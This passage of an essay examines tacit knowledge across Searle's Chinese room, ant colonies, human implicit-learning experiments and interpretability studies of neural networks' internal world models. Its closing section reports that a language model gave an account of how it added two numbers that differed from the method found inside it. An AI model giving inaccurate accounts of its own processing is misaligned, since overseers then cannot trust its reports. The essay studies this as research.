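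According to the *systems reply*, the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and stored symbols, and the whole system understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains this as the objection that Searle's story focuses on the wrong agent. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still understand no Chinese.

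Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that if the man contains a system, he must understand whatever it understands. Friedman's simulated ants give a reason to doubt this. Suppose someone with an exceptional memory works through the simulation in his head, one ant at a time, without knowing what the numbers stand for. The numbers he remembers will come to form a trail to the food. They will affect every later step he calculates, yet he may never notice the trail. So a structure in his head can guide what he does without his knowing it is there. This weakens Searle's answer, but it doesn't show that the system of numbers understands anything. Supporters of the systems reply still need a reason to think the whole understands, and Searle complained that they simply insist on it.

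Searle holds that causal features of the brain produce thought in people and animals. No neuron understands Chinese, so on his view a colony might also understand something that no ant does, but only if it had causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. He left it to science to find out what those powers are. A scent trail's real connection with food would not satisfy him. He argued that if the room were inside a robot and some of the symbols came from its camera, the man would still only be matching shapes.

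### Hofstadter's talking colony

In *Ant Fugue*, a dialogue from his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined an ant colony that understands. An anteater describes his friend Aunt Hillary, a well-educated colony. He eats individual ants but is on excellent terms with colonies. He talks to Aunt Hillary by drawing trails in the ground and watching how the ants' own trails change in response.

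In the dialogue, ants form teams and the teams form larger teams, the highest of which the anteater calls symbols. A single ant means no more than a single letter in a novel. Aunt Hillary's ants once made up a different colony with a different character, until a storm scattered them and the survivors regrouped. Her thoughts therefore depend on how the ants are organised, and someone who examined the ants one by one would not find a thought.

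Hofstadter's symbols would be explicit representations in the sense used here, because other processes in the colony use them, but they would be spread over many ants. Bishop, Nasuto and colleagues (2013), in *Playing HeX with Aunt Hilary*, object that he gives little detail about how ants could achieve this. They tried to supply that detail by organising simple simulated ants to play the board game Hex.

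Real colonies seem poorly suited to storing many symbols of this kind. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* points out that social insects lack a clear network structure. Given enough time, almost every ant in a laboratory nest meets almost every other, mostly without recognising which ant it has met. The nest's layout keeps some ants near each other, but this structure is far looser than the connections between neurons. A colony may therefore struggle to keep many patterns distinct and reuse each one later. This is evidence against a real Aunt Hillary, but not against Hofstadter's claim that a brain's symbols exist only at a level above its neurons.

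### Tracking, knowing and understanding

A colony *tracks* something if the colony's state changes with it, as foraging changes with hunger. We can also say that a colony *knows* where food is, if knowing requires only stored information that guides the ants and can be wrong and then corrected. But this knowledge is narrow, closer to the state of Evans's rat, which can use what it learned only to avoid the food that made it sick, than to a person's belief.

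An experiment with garden ants suggests that their use of a trail is similarly restricted. In Freas and colleagues' account, one arm of a maze led to sugar and the other to bitter quinine, an electric shock or both, and the punished side varied at random. When a pheromone trail marked the punished arm, the ants stopped preferring that arm, but they chose it no less often than chance. They had learned to ignore the trail but not to treat it as a warning, although they could learn to avoid a different odour that marked punishment. Other researchers reported that Pharaoh's ants lay a special "no entry" scent, but later attempts to replicate this failed.

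In 2019, according to Prospect, researchers at Stanford and at Volda University College in Norway proposed training whole colonies to forage more or less when the light changes, then presenting an ambiguous cue to see whether the ants react with anxiety. They wanted to test a colony's emotional state, but the training alone would give evidence about what a colony knows. The researchers would have to check whether individual ants had learned what the light meant, because if they had, the colony's response might be no more than the sum of theirs.

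*Understanding* requires more than either. Hills's account excludes any colony, since a colony can't explain anything. Lipton's is less strict, and allows that someone who can't explain why Mars seems to reverse may still show insight by predicting what will happen in a new case. The crazy ants that cleared beads around tuna oil, with no load to move, did badly by this standard too. One mistake in an artificial situation isn't decisive, since people who understand a task can also be fooled. A colony would give better evidence of understanding if it stopped clearing beads around oil after several trials without a load but kept clearing them for loads, and if no single ant had learned the difference.

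## What people gain when they can state what they know

People can describe some of what they learn, but they also learn a good deal that they can't describe. This makes it possible to study what a system gains from being able to state what it knows. Ant colonies don't allow that comparison, because they can't state anything. Since the 1960s, psychologists have given people tasks with hidden rules and compared their performance with what they can say about the rules. Arthur Reber, who started this research, used the term *implicit learning* for learning that people can't describe.

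### Letter strings with a hidden grammar

In 1967 Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that looked random but followed a *finite-state grammar*. Such a grammar is a set of points with letters on the routes between them, and every path from the start to an end spells a permitted string. Here is a small example:

| At point | Write | Then go to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | M | 2 |
| 1 (start) | V | 3 |
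| 2 | T | 2 |
| 2 | V | 4 |
| 3 | X | 2 |
| 4 | R | 3 |
| 4 | T, or nothing | end |

This grammar permits MTTV, because M leads to point 2, each T leads back to it, and V leads to point 4, where the string can end. It also permits VXVRXVT, which passes through point 4 twice. It excludes MXVT, because only T or V can follow an initial M. Several experiments used a larger grammar, described in the review chapter *Implicit learning*, that also permits the first two strings and excludes the third.

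After the memorising, Reber asked his participants to sort 44 new strings by whether they followed the rules. They sorted 79 per cent correctly, while guessing would have got about half right (Shanks and St. John, 1994, *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*). Yet they could not report the rules they had apparently used. Reber concluded that they had worked out the rules unconsciously.

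Shanks and St. John argued that researchers who want to demonstrate unconscious learning must meet two conditions. The *Information Criterion* requires them to ask about the information that people used. The *Sensitivity Criterion* requires them to ask questions that bring out everything relevant that people consciously know. Asking "what were the rules?" may fail both, since participants may have learned something other than rules, and people can recognise many things that they can't recall unprompted.

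In the small grammar above, for instance, someone could reject MXVT just because she had never seen M next to X. But if she knew only which pairs of letters were allowed, she would wrongly accept MVXVT, because its pairs (MV, VX, XV and VT) all occur in permitted strings. The grammar does not allow X to follow V at point 4.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, found that people do make this kind of mistake. On a scale where zero means guessing, their participants scored 22 at telling permitted strings from strings with forbidden pairs, but only 7 when the strings had permitted pairs in the wrong order. In another test, participants rated how familiar pairs seemed. Of the 25 pairs they had seen, they judged only three less familiar than any new pair. Knowledge of pairs, together with some knowledge of how strings begin and end, could explain nearly all of their success.

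Other participants knew more than pairs of letters. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) had people judge isolated parts of strings. In one version, people saw an opening such as VXT and judged which letters could come next. They were sensitive to wrong orders even in the middle of a string, and their judgements could account for how well they sorted whole strings. They revealed less when asked to say what they knew.

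The best evidence for abstract knowledge comes from experiments that change the materials. Gerry Altmann and colleagues showed people letter strings and then played them sequences of tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. Seeing the letters first improved people's judgements of the tones by about 5 percentage points. Remembered letter pairs can't explain this. Shanks and St. John reply that a simple regularity might, such as the first two symbols never being the same, and that people might be able to report it if asked. That is possible, but knowing such a regularity would still be abstract knowledge.

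The critics have a strong case against unconscious rules, but recognising the letter pair MT as familiar is not the same as stating anything. In a 1978 experiment by Reber and Rhianon Allen, people justified only 821 of 2,000 judgements, most often by citing a pair of letters. So they could state part of what they knew, and more of it came out when a researcher supplied the right prompts.

### The sugar factory

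Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent's best-known task asks people to run a simulated sugar factory. In each round they set the size of the workforce, from 1 to 12, and try to keep output at 9, which stands for 9,000 tons. Said, Engelhart and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model*, give the equation that controls the factory:

next output = 2 × workforce − current output + u

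Here u is −1, 0 or 1 at random, and the program keeps output between 1 and 12. Any output from 8 to 10 counts as on target. The participants don't know the equation.

Suppose output starts at 6, u is zero throughout, and a participant sets the workforce at 8. Output rises to 16 − 6 = 10, which is on target, so she sensibly keeps the workforce at 8. Output then falls to 16 − 10 = 6. If she still doesn't change the workforce, output returns to 10. Someone who knew the equation would instead aim for a workforce halfway between the current output and the target. Once output reached 9, a workforce of 9 would keep it on target in the next round whatever the value of u.

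Berry and Broadbent (1984) found in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* that practice made people better at controlling a system but no better at answering written questions about it. People who heard an explanation of how the system worked answered more questions correctly but controlled it no better. The explanation did improve control when participants also had to talk through their decisions as they made them, which suggests that they needed both the explanation and help applying it.

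Shanks and St. John think the questionnaire may have tested for the wrong kind of knowledge. A participant might remember that when output was 6, a workforce of 8 brought it to 10, and repeat the choice next time. She could then improve without learning any general rule, and questions about the system's structure would not reveal what she knew. Said and colleagues describe computer models that work this way, storing each situation with the choice made and its result. They also report an earlier finding that a few simple habits, such as starting with a workforce of 7, 8 or 9 and making small adjustments, could explain up to 86 per cent of people's first ten choices.

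If people work from remembered cases, they have a model of the factory, because the cases match how it behaves and guide their choices. Each case is explicit, since the person retrieves and uses it, but the equation is not stored anywhere.

### Attempts to settle the dispute

Researchers can avoid arguing about questionnaires by looking for something that affects conscious and unconscious learning in opposite ways. Neil Hayes and Broadbent reported such a result in 1988. Their participants tried to make a computer "person" friendly by choosing how friendly to be towards it. In one version, the computer responded to the participant's latest choice, and people could describe this accurately. In the other, it responded to the previous choice, and people described it badly. Hayes and Broadbent changed the rule partway through. The change hurt performance more in the version people could describe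 when they also had to produce random letters or digits, but more in the other version when they didn't.

This looked like good evidence for two systems, only one of which needs the limited memory that people use for conscious reasoning. But when Robin Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993, they found about equal damage in both versions, with or without the extra task.

Other researchers measured how quickly people pressed a key for each light that came on, without telling them that the lights followed a repeating sequence such as DBCACBDCBA. People got faster even if they didn't notice the sequence. However, B and C each appear three times in this sequence and A and D only twice, so people could get faster by favouring the more common lights. Shanks and colleagues ran a comparison group in which each light came on as often as it did in the sequence, but in no fixed order. People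 who reported no knowledge of the sequence did not speed up significantly more than that group.

Zoltan Dienes has favoured a different test of whether people know that they know. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people were right about 65 per cent of letter strings when they said they were literally guessing. Their confidence was not reliably related to their accuracy. The sample was small and scores varied widely, and some people may say "guess" when they mean "not sure". Still, the test measures people's awareness of their own knowledge, which a list of remembered fragments leaves out. Dienes and Perner (2002) argue in *The Metacognitive Implications of the Implicit-Explicit Distinction* that when people don't know that they know something they have learned, this justifies calling the knowledge implicit.

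The dispute continues. In a later reply to commentators, Shanks and St. John stood by their conclusion that there is almost no evidence for learning outside awareness. The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013), not to be confused with Arthur Reber, attributes the controversy to defining such learning by an absence of awareness, which nobody can prove. Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, point out that many supposed measures of implicit learning require conscious reflection, such as deciding whether a string is grammatical. Measuring reaction times avoids this, but *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (2024) reports three experiments in which reaction times revealed no learning of the grammar.

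Both sides accept that people can often do more than they can report. Shanks and St. John say so explicitly and deny only that this shows the learning was unconscious. The finding both sides accept is enough to show that competence does not require being able to state what one knows.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for it

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that people who master a skill often go on to change how they represent it. She called this *representational redescription*. In *Beyond modularity*, she describes it as a process by which information already in a system gradually becomes explicit knowledge that the system itself can use. A beginner at the piano may be able to play a piece only from the start. Later she can use parts of the same sequence separately, so she can begin in the middle or play variations on the piece.

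The pianist doesn't need to describe the piece to do this. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, knowledge first becomes available to other parts of the mind, and only later to consciousness and speech. Some benefits that people credit to words may therefore come from that earlier change.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The cognizer's innards*, applied the idea of representational redescription to neural networks. James McClelland had trained a network to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. In *Taking Development Seriously*, he recalls that the network captured the knowledge but did not address redescription, which mattered more to Karmiloff-Smith. Carassa and Tirassa object that her theory is about how people use knowledge, not how they represent it. Shultz (1994), in *The challenge of representational redescription*, argued that some computer models already redescribed what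 they had learned, and that psychologists still had to produce convincing evidence that people do.

In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) distinguish three main levels of explicitness. Suppose someone sees a cat. At the first level, she has an internal state whose function is to indicate that this is a cat, and she acts on it. At the second, she also represents this as something known. At the third, she represents that she herself knows it. People who sort letter strings correctly while believing that they are guessing have not reached the second level.

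Representing something as true or false matters too. Dienes and Perner imagine a simple mind that acts on everything it represents as though it were true. If a child with such a mind represented a banana as a telephone, she would become confused about what bananas are. To know that she is only pretending, she has to represent the difference between what is true and what isn't. The same ability seems necessary for criticism, since nobody can question a belief without considering that it might be false, though they can do this without saying the belief aloud.

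### Transfer, recombination, criticism and teaching

People who can describe what they have learned often perform better. In *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning*, seven people who became aware of a pattern in an invented language judged 80 per cent of items correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the seven who remained unaware. A comparison like this can't show whether awareness improved performance, because people who learn more may also have more to describe.

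A general rule should help most with *transfer*. If the sugar factory's target changed from 9 to 4 while output was 8, someone who knew the equation could immediately set the workforce at 6. Someone who remembered only cases that led to 9 might have to start again. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd reported that boys who had heard an explanation of refraction were no better than others at hitting an underwater target with darts, but adapted faster when he changed its depth. Judd gave few figures, but the result fits the theory well. Dienes and Berry (1997) likewise argue that implicit knowledge is often relatively inflexible in new domains, though the experiment with tones shows that some of it does transfer.

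The best-known evidence for *recombination* comes from children's drawings. In 1990 Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house, a man or an animal that doesn't exist. Those aged about five mostly changed the shape or size of parts or left some out. Older children also moved parts around and borrowed from other things, for example by giving a house wings. She concluded that the younger ones could draw a house but could not yet break the procedure into parts. Later researchers got younger children to draw a man with two heads by showing them an example, so part of the difficulty may have been coming up with the idea.

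The evidence on *criticism* is mostly indirect. To correct a habit, a person must first be able to hold it back, and inner speech seems to help with that. In *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, people learned a sequence and then had to avoid reproducing it. The researchers blocked inner speech in one group and had another group tap a foot instead. Only the foot-tapping group could avoid the sequence, though both groups apparently knew it equally well. Words may therefore help people control what they know even when the words add nothing to that knowledge.

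*Teaching* is the benefit most closely tied to words, and the one Hills's account of understanding emphasizes most. Robert Mathews and colleagues interrupted people learning a letter grammar and asked them to instruct an imaginary partner. Real partners who received these instructions sorted strings less well than the people who had written them. The instructions consisted mainly of permitted pairs and other short sequences, the same sort of fragments that Perruchet and Pacteau found. Neither the learners nor their partners needed a correct account of the grammar for the instructions to be useful.

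### When a rule or description does harm

A statable rule can also make people worse at a task. In the 1970s, Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder gave children blocks to balance on a narrow bar, some with extra weight at one end. The youngest children often succeeded by feeling which way a block tipped and moving it. Children a few years older placed every block at its middle, and when the weighted ones fell, some said those blocks could not be balanced. Older children took the weight into account and succeeded again. The middle group were slow to criticise their own theory, even though it was open to criticism.

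Describing what one has seen can make it harder to recognise, even when the description involves no false theory. Polanyi had observed that people recognise faces without being able to say how. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber's face. Those who described it were less likely to pick him out of a line-up. When more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment for a report published in 2014, describing the face shortly before the line-up reduced correct choices by about 16 percentage points. When people described it straight after the film and waited 20 minutes before the line-up, the reduction was only about 4 points. The description probably made their memory of the face harder to use for a while, rather than erasing it.

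## Models recovered from neural networks by decoding and testing

A network that outputs only moves in a board game can't describe what it has learned, so researchers can't compare its behavior with its reports, as psychologists do with people. Instead, they look inside the network using probes and interventions, and test it on tasks it should fail if it has no model of its environment. These methods have sometimes led to opposite conclusions about the same network.

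### The Othello network

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's, so one move can change squares far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the type of neural network used in language models to predict the next move in a board game from the earlier moves. Each move was only a label for a square, and the training data didn't describe the board or the rules. The network still learned to predict legal moves almost every time. It might have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the board.

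*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second possibility with a story about a creature that calls out legal moves during someone's game of Othello. The creature turns out to have arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. If someone swapped a seed and the calls changed to match the new arrangement, the seeds would have to be guiding the calls.

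To look for a representation of the board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, did badly, but more powerful probes, each a small neural network, did well. However, a probe that powerful might itself be computing the board from a record of the moves.

Interventions helped remove this doubt. Suppose the player to move has a disc on c4, the opponent has one on d4, and e4 is empty. A move to e4 is legal because it traps the disc on d4. If a researcher edits the activations so that d4 appears to belong to the player, there is nothing left to trap in that row, and the network should stop predicting e4 unless another line makes it legal. Li and colleagues made such edits, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction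 to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board representation plays a causal role in the predictions.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes a disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. If ownership is 1 for the player to move and −1 for the opponent, and the turn is 1 for black and −1 for white, then the disc is black when the two numbers match and white when they differ. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two black cases average zero, and so do the sums for the two white cases, so no threshold can separate the black cases from the white ones.

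Linear probes trained to report whose disc was on each square, rather than its colour, were highly accurate by the network's fourth layer. Adding or subtracting a direction in the activations was enough to change the predicted moves. The first researchers had missed this simple representation of the board because they probed for colour, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a model.

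*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and compared their internal representations. It found further support for the claim that such models learn the board.

### A board assembled from local rules

The board is an explicit representation in Dennett's sense, since the network reads and uses it. Researchers who analyzed an eight-layer Othello network in 2024 found that it works out the board with many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. One such rule might cover only the capture of d4 from e4. A person would apply a single rule after every move, looking along each line from the new disc and turning over whatever it has trapped. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it had only the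 local rules.

An earlier result is consistent with this. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe could read the board even from a single-layer network. One layer has little capacity to replay a game move by move, so the network probably relies on shortcuts.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves. A network working from the board should then give the same label to any two sequences that lead to the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a network already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one of the same design without that training scored 0.71. The network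 already trained on Othello was worse at giving different labels to different positions, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It was especially likely to confuse positions that had the same legal moves.

But in the same study, when the task was to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the trained network was right 96 per cent of the time after further training, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one. Its experience of the game had clearly taught it something about the board. The results with arbitrary labels may show only that the network doesn't readily use this knowledge when it has few examples and the task has no natural connection with the game.

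### A taxi network with an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to give directions in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, then listed moves such as "north" or "south-west". One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

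Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Vafa and colleagues argued that legal turns are weak evidence of a map. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would still make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

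They therefore looked further ahead. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. For the *compression* test, they took continuations that a network accepted after one such route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The *distinction* test checked whether the network accepted different continuations after routes that differed in intersection or destination. They also tried detours, replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones.

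| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid trips, 10% detours | Valid trips, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes usually failed when a trip included even one detour. Its training trips averaged roughly 40 turns, so if each turn has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a detour, about two-thirds of such trips will have none. At that detour rate, the network produced valid routes 69 per cent of the time, which suggests that it failed on nearly every trip that included a detour.

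Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's directions implied. Their program kept the real intersections in place and added a false street only when the directions required one. The map from the wandering network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

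The same tests revealed a difference between two Othello networks that had looked alike in earlier tests. A network trained on artificially generated games passed, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as a game included unexpected moves. Expert play and efficient driving may be poor training data for learning a map, because they rarely show what happens after a bad choice.

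Language models did poorly too. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so any statement that can be added to one can be added to the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its low score from 2024 is poor evidence about them.

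### The map inside the taxi network

In a September 2026 preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the network trained on random wandering and found a largely accurate map in its activations. For each intersection they computed a feature, the average difference that being there made to the activations. These features identified the taxi's location with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of the intersections tested.

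They then tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but in different directions, and waited until the taxi reached one of them. They then subtracted that intersection's feature from the activations and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network made the move that leads to the destination from the other intersection. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in only 8 per cent of cases when they used the features of random intersections.

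The network also represents streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's feature, supplied a move, and measured which other intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent. Separate activations encode the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed these activations, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

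Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal turns behind the impossible map to the network losing track of the taxi's location. The features of more than 4,500 intersections mostly lie within 244 dimensions of the activations, so they overlap, much as the patterns for "cat" and "dog" shared a unit in the earlier example. The signal for the current intersection weakens on long trips when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. The feature of another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. A map-drawing program that assumes the network has tracked the taxi's location correctly has to record that turn as a street.

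Reducing the interference at these moments cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the kind of failure. Reinforcing the correct position after every move lowered the share of ordinary trips with an illegal turn from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent and raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. But success on trips with frequent detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so errors in tracking position explain only part of the network's failures on detours.

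Many slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features. A taxi that is briefly lost will often still make a legal turn and then recover its position from its memory of recent turns. Vafa's team had interpreted the tendency to group states by their legal next moves as a sign that networks lack a proper model. This network has both that tendency and a map, and the tendency makes the map more reliable.

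The older conclusion holds up much better for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13 per cent of intersections from one and 17 per cent from the other. Both networks could head in roughly the right direction, but they had little of the map that would have helped them after a wrong turn.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network could also go from describing orbits to explaining them by a force. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

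They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, and a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different formula for them in each of five samples of solar systems. Some did not involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The researchers concluded that the network behaved as if it had a separate law for each sample.

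They also gave small tests to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly bad, although Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. But the instructions didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. All three models have newer successors, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

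Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that part of the problem was how the original network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separately labelled bins. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. It learned the order of the bins only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

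How far back a network could look then determined what it learned. Newton's law needs only the two latest positions, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)².

Here a is the acceleration due to gravity, which points towards the sun. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around the sun, in units where a has size 1, and take a time step of 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), then a is (−1, 0) and the next position is

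(2, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) + (−0.04, 0) = (0.980, 0.199).

This is correct to three decimal places. A network that has access to 100 earlier positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue it.

Liu and colleagues' networks seem to have done this. In networks given two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. In networks given 100 positions, these figures were roughly reversed. The networks given 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

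So a network can predict orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law, but it isn't necessarily relying on a jumble of tricks. An ellipse describes a real regularity in how planets move, and a network that predicts by fitting one has a model of the orbit, though not of gravity. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, and since the force depends only on the planet's position, a probe might recover the force from a network that never uses it. They also trained their own, simpler networks, so the original network may not have been fitting ellipses.

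Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing an implicit world model. Vafa's team compare a network with a particular model that they specify beforehand, so their test can show that the network lacks that model, but not that it has no world model at all.

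### The same picture drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. To produce the second, the researchers gave a copy of the first network random weights and trained it in the standard way until it reproduced the skull.

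The pictures look the same, but the networks produce them differently. Kumar and colleagues displayed each unit's output as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units deal with features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides match only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation *unified* and *factored*, and the trained network's *fractured* and *entangled*.

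A much simpler case shows how symmetry can be built in or merely reproduced. Suppose two networks have to output a point's distance from a centre line, given its position x, which is positive on the right and negative on the left. The first computes |x|. The second adds the outputs of two units, one that gives x on the right and 0 on the left, and another that gives −x on the left and 0 on the right. Both networks output 3 at x = 3 and x = −3. Doubling one weight in each makes the first network output 6 at both points, but the second outputs 6 at one and still 3 at the other.

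Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on the skull networks by changing individual weights. In the bred network, a change could open the mouth or make an eye wink, and the picture usually remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture without any clear pattern.

The comparison shows a limit on what anyone can infer from behaviour. Evans's two speakers had already shown that systems can agree on every sentence but differ internally, and Kumar and colleagues built a real pair of such systems. No test of the colour at each position could tell their two networks apart. The theorem that recovers probabilities from an agent's choices has the same limitation.

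It is uncertain whether large language models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten instead of nine each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. Three trials are very few, and the taxi network suggests that a model could instead have one procedure for adding and sometimes apply it to the wrong numbers.

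Watching a network's output take shape doesn't reveal its procedure either. *TACIT* (Medeiros, 2026), an unreviewed paper, presents a network that turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution in ten steps. The network is named after Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. The whole path appears abruptly about 70 per cent of the way through. This is a good example of a solution reached without words, but the pictures show only when the path becomes visible, not how the network found it.

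### One model or many rules

A unified model can contain many separate facts. No short rule generates the streets of Manhattan, so even a perfect map has to list them. The taxi network's map is unified because different routes to an intersection lead to much the same internal state, and the next turn depends on that state. The researchers could move the taxi with the same edit, whatever route it had taken. If the network had learned its turns separately for each route, each route would have needed its own edit.

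The Othello network has a single explicit representation of the board that all its predictions can draw on. But its rule for how discs change sides is tacit and, on the best available evidence, lacks the kind of common cause that Davies's test for tacit knowledge requires. As with Evans's speaker, damaging the network would test this directly. If a single mechanism handles captures, damaging it should cause errors all over the board, while damaging one local rule should affect only a few squares.

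Errors in ordinary use are harder to interpret. A network may take a wrong turn after a detour because it has only parts of a map, or because it has an accurate map but has lost track of its position. Correcting the network's position can distinguish these cases, because the correction helps only if the network has a usable map.

The difference can also be one of degree, since a rule may cover a single square, a whole edge of the board or every capture in the game. It can change during training too. In one run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the intersection features encoded which turns were legal before they reliably distinguished one intersection from another, so the network seems to have first grouped intersections by the turns available there.

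## What language models can report about their own processing

Researchers can ask a language model how it arrived at an answer, which they can't do with a network that outputs only moves or street directions. They can then compare the model's account with what they find inside it. In the best-known comparison, a model added two numbers by one method but said it had used a different one.

### Two paths to 95

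Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of features, then traced how the features affected one another. They found two parallel paths. One approximates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to produce a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" produces "ends in 5".

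Neither path is enough alone, because the first is imprecise and the second only shows that the answer ends in 5. The nearest such numbers to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the two results together give 95. The rough path can be off by a few units and the answer will still be right, and neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

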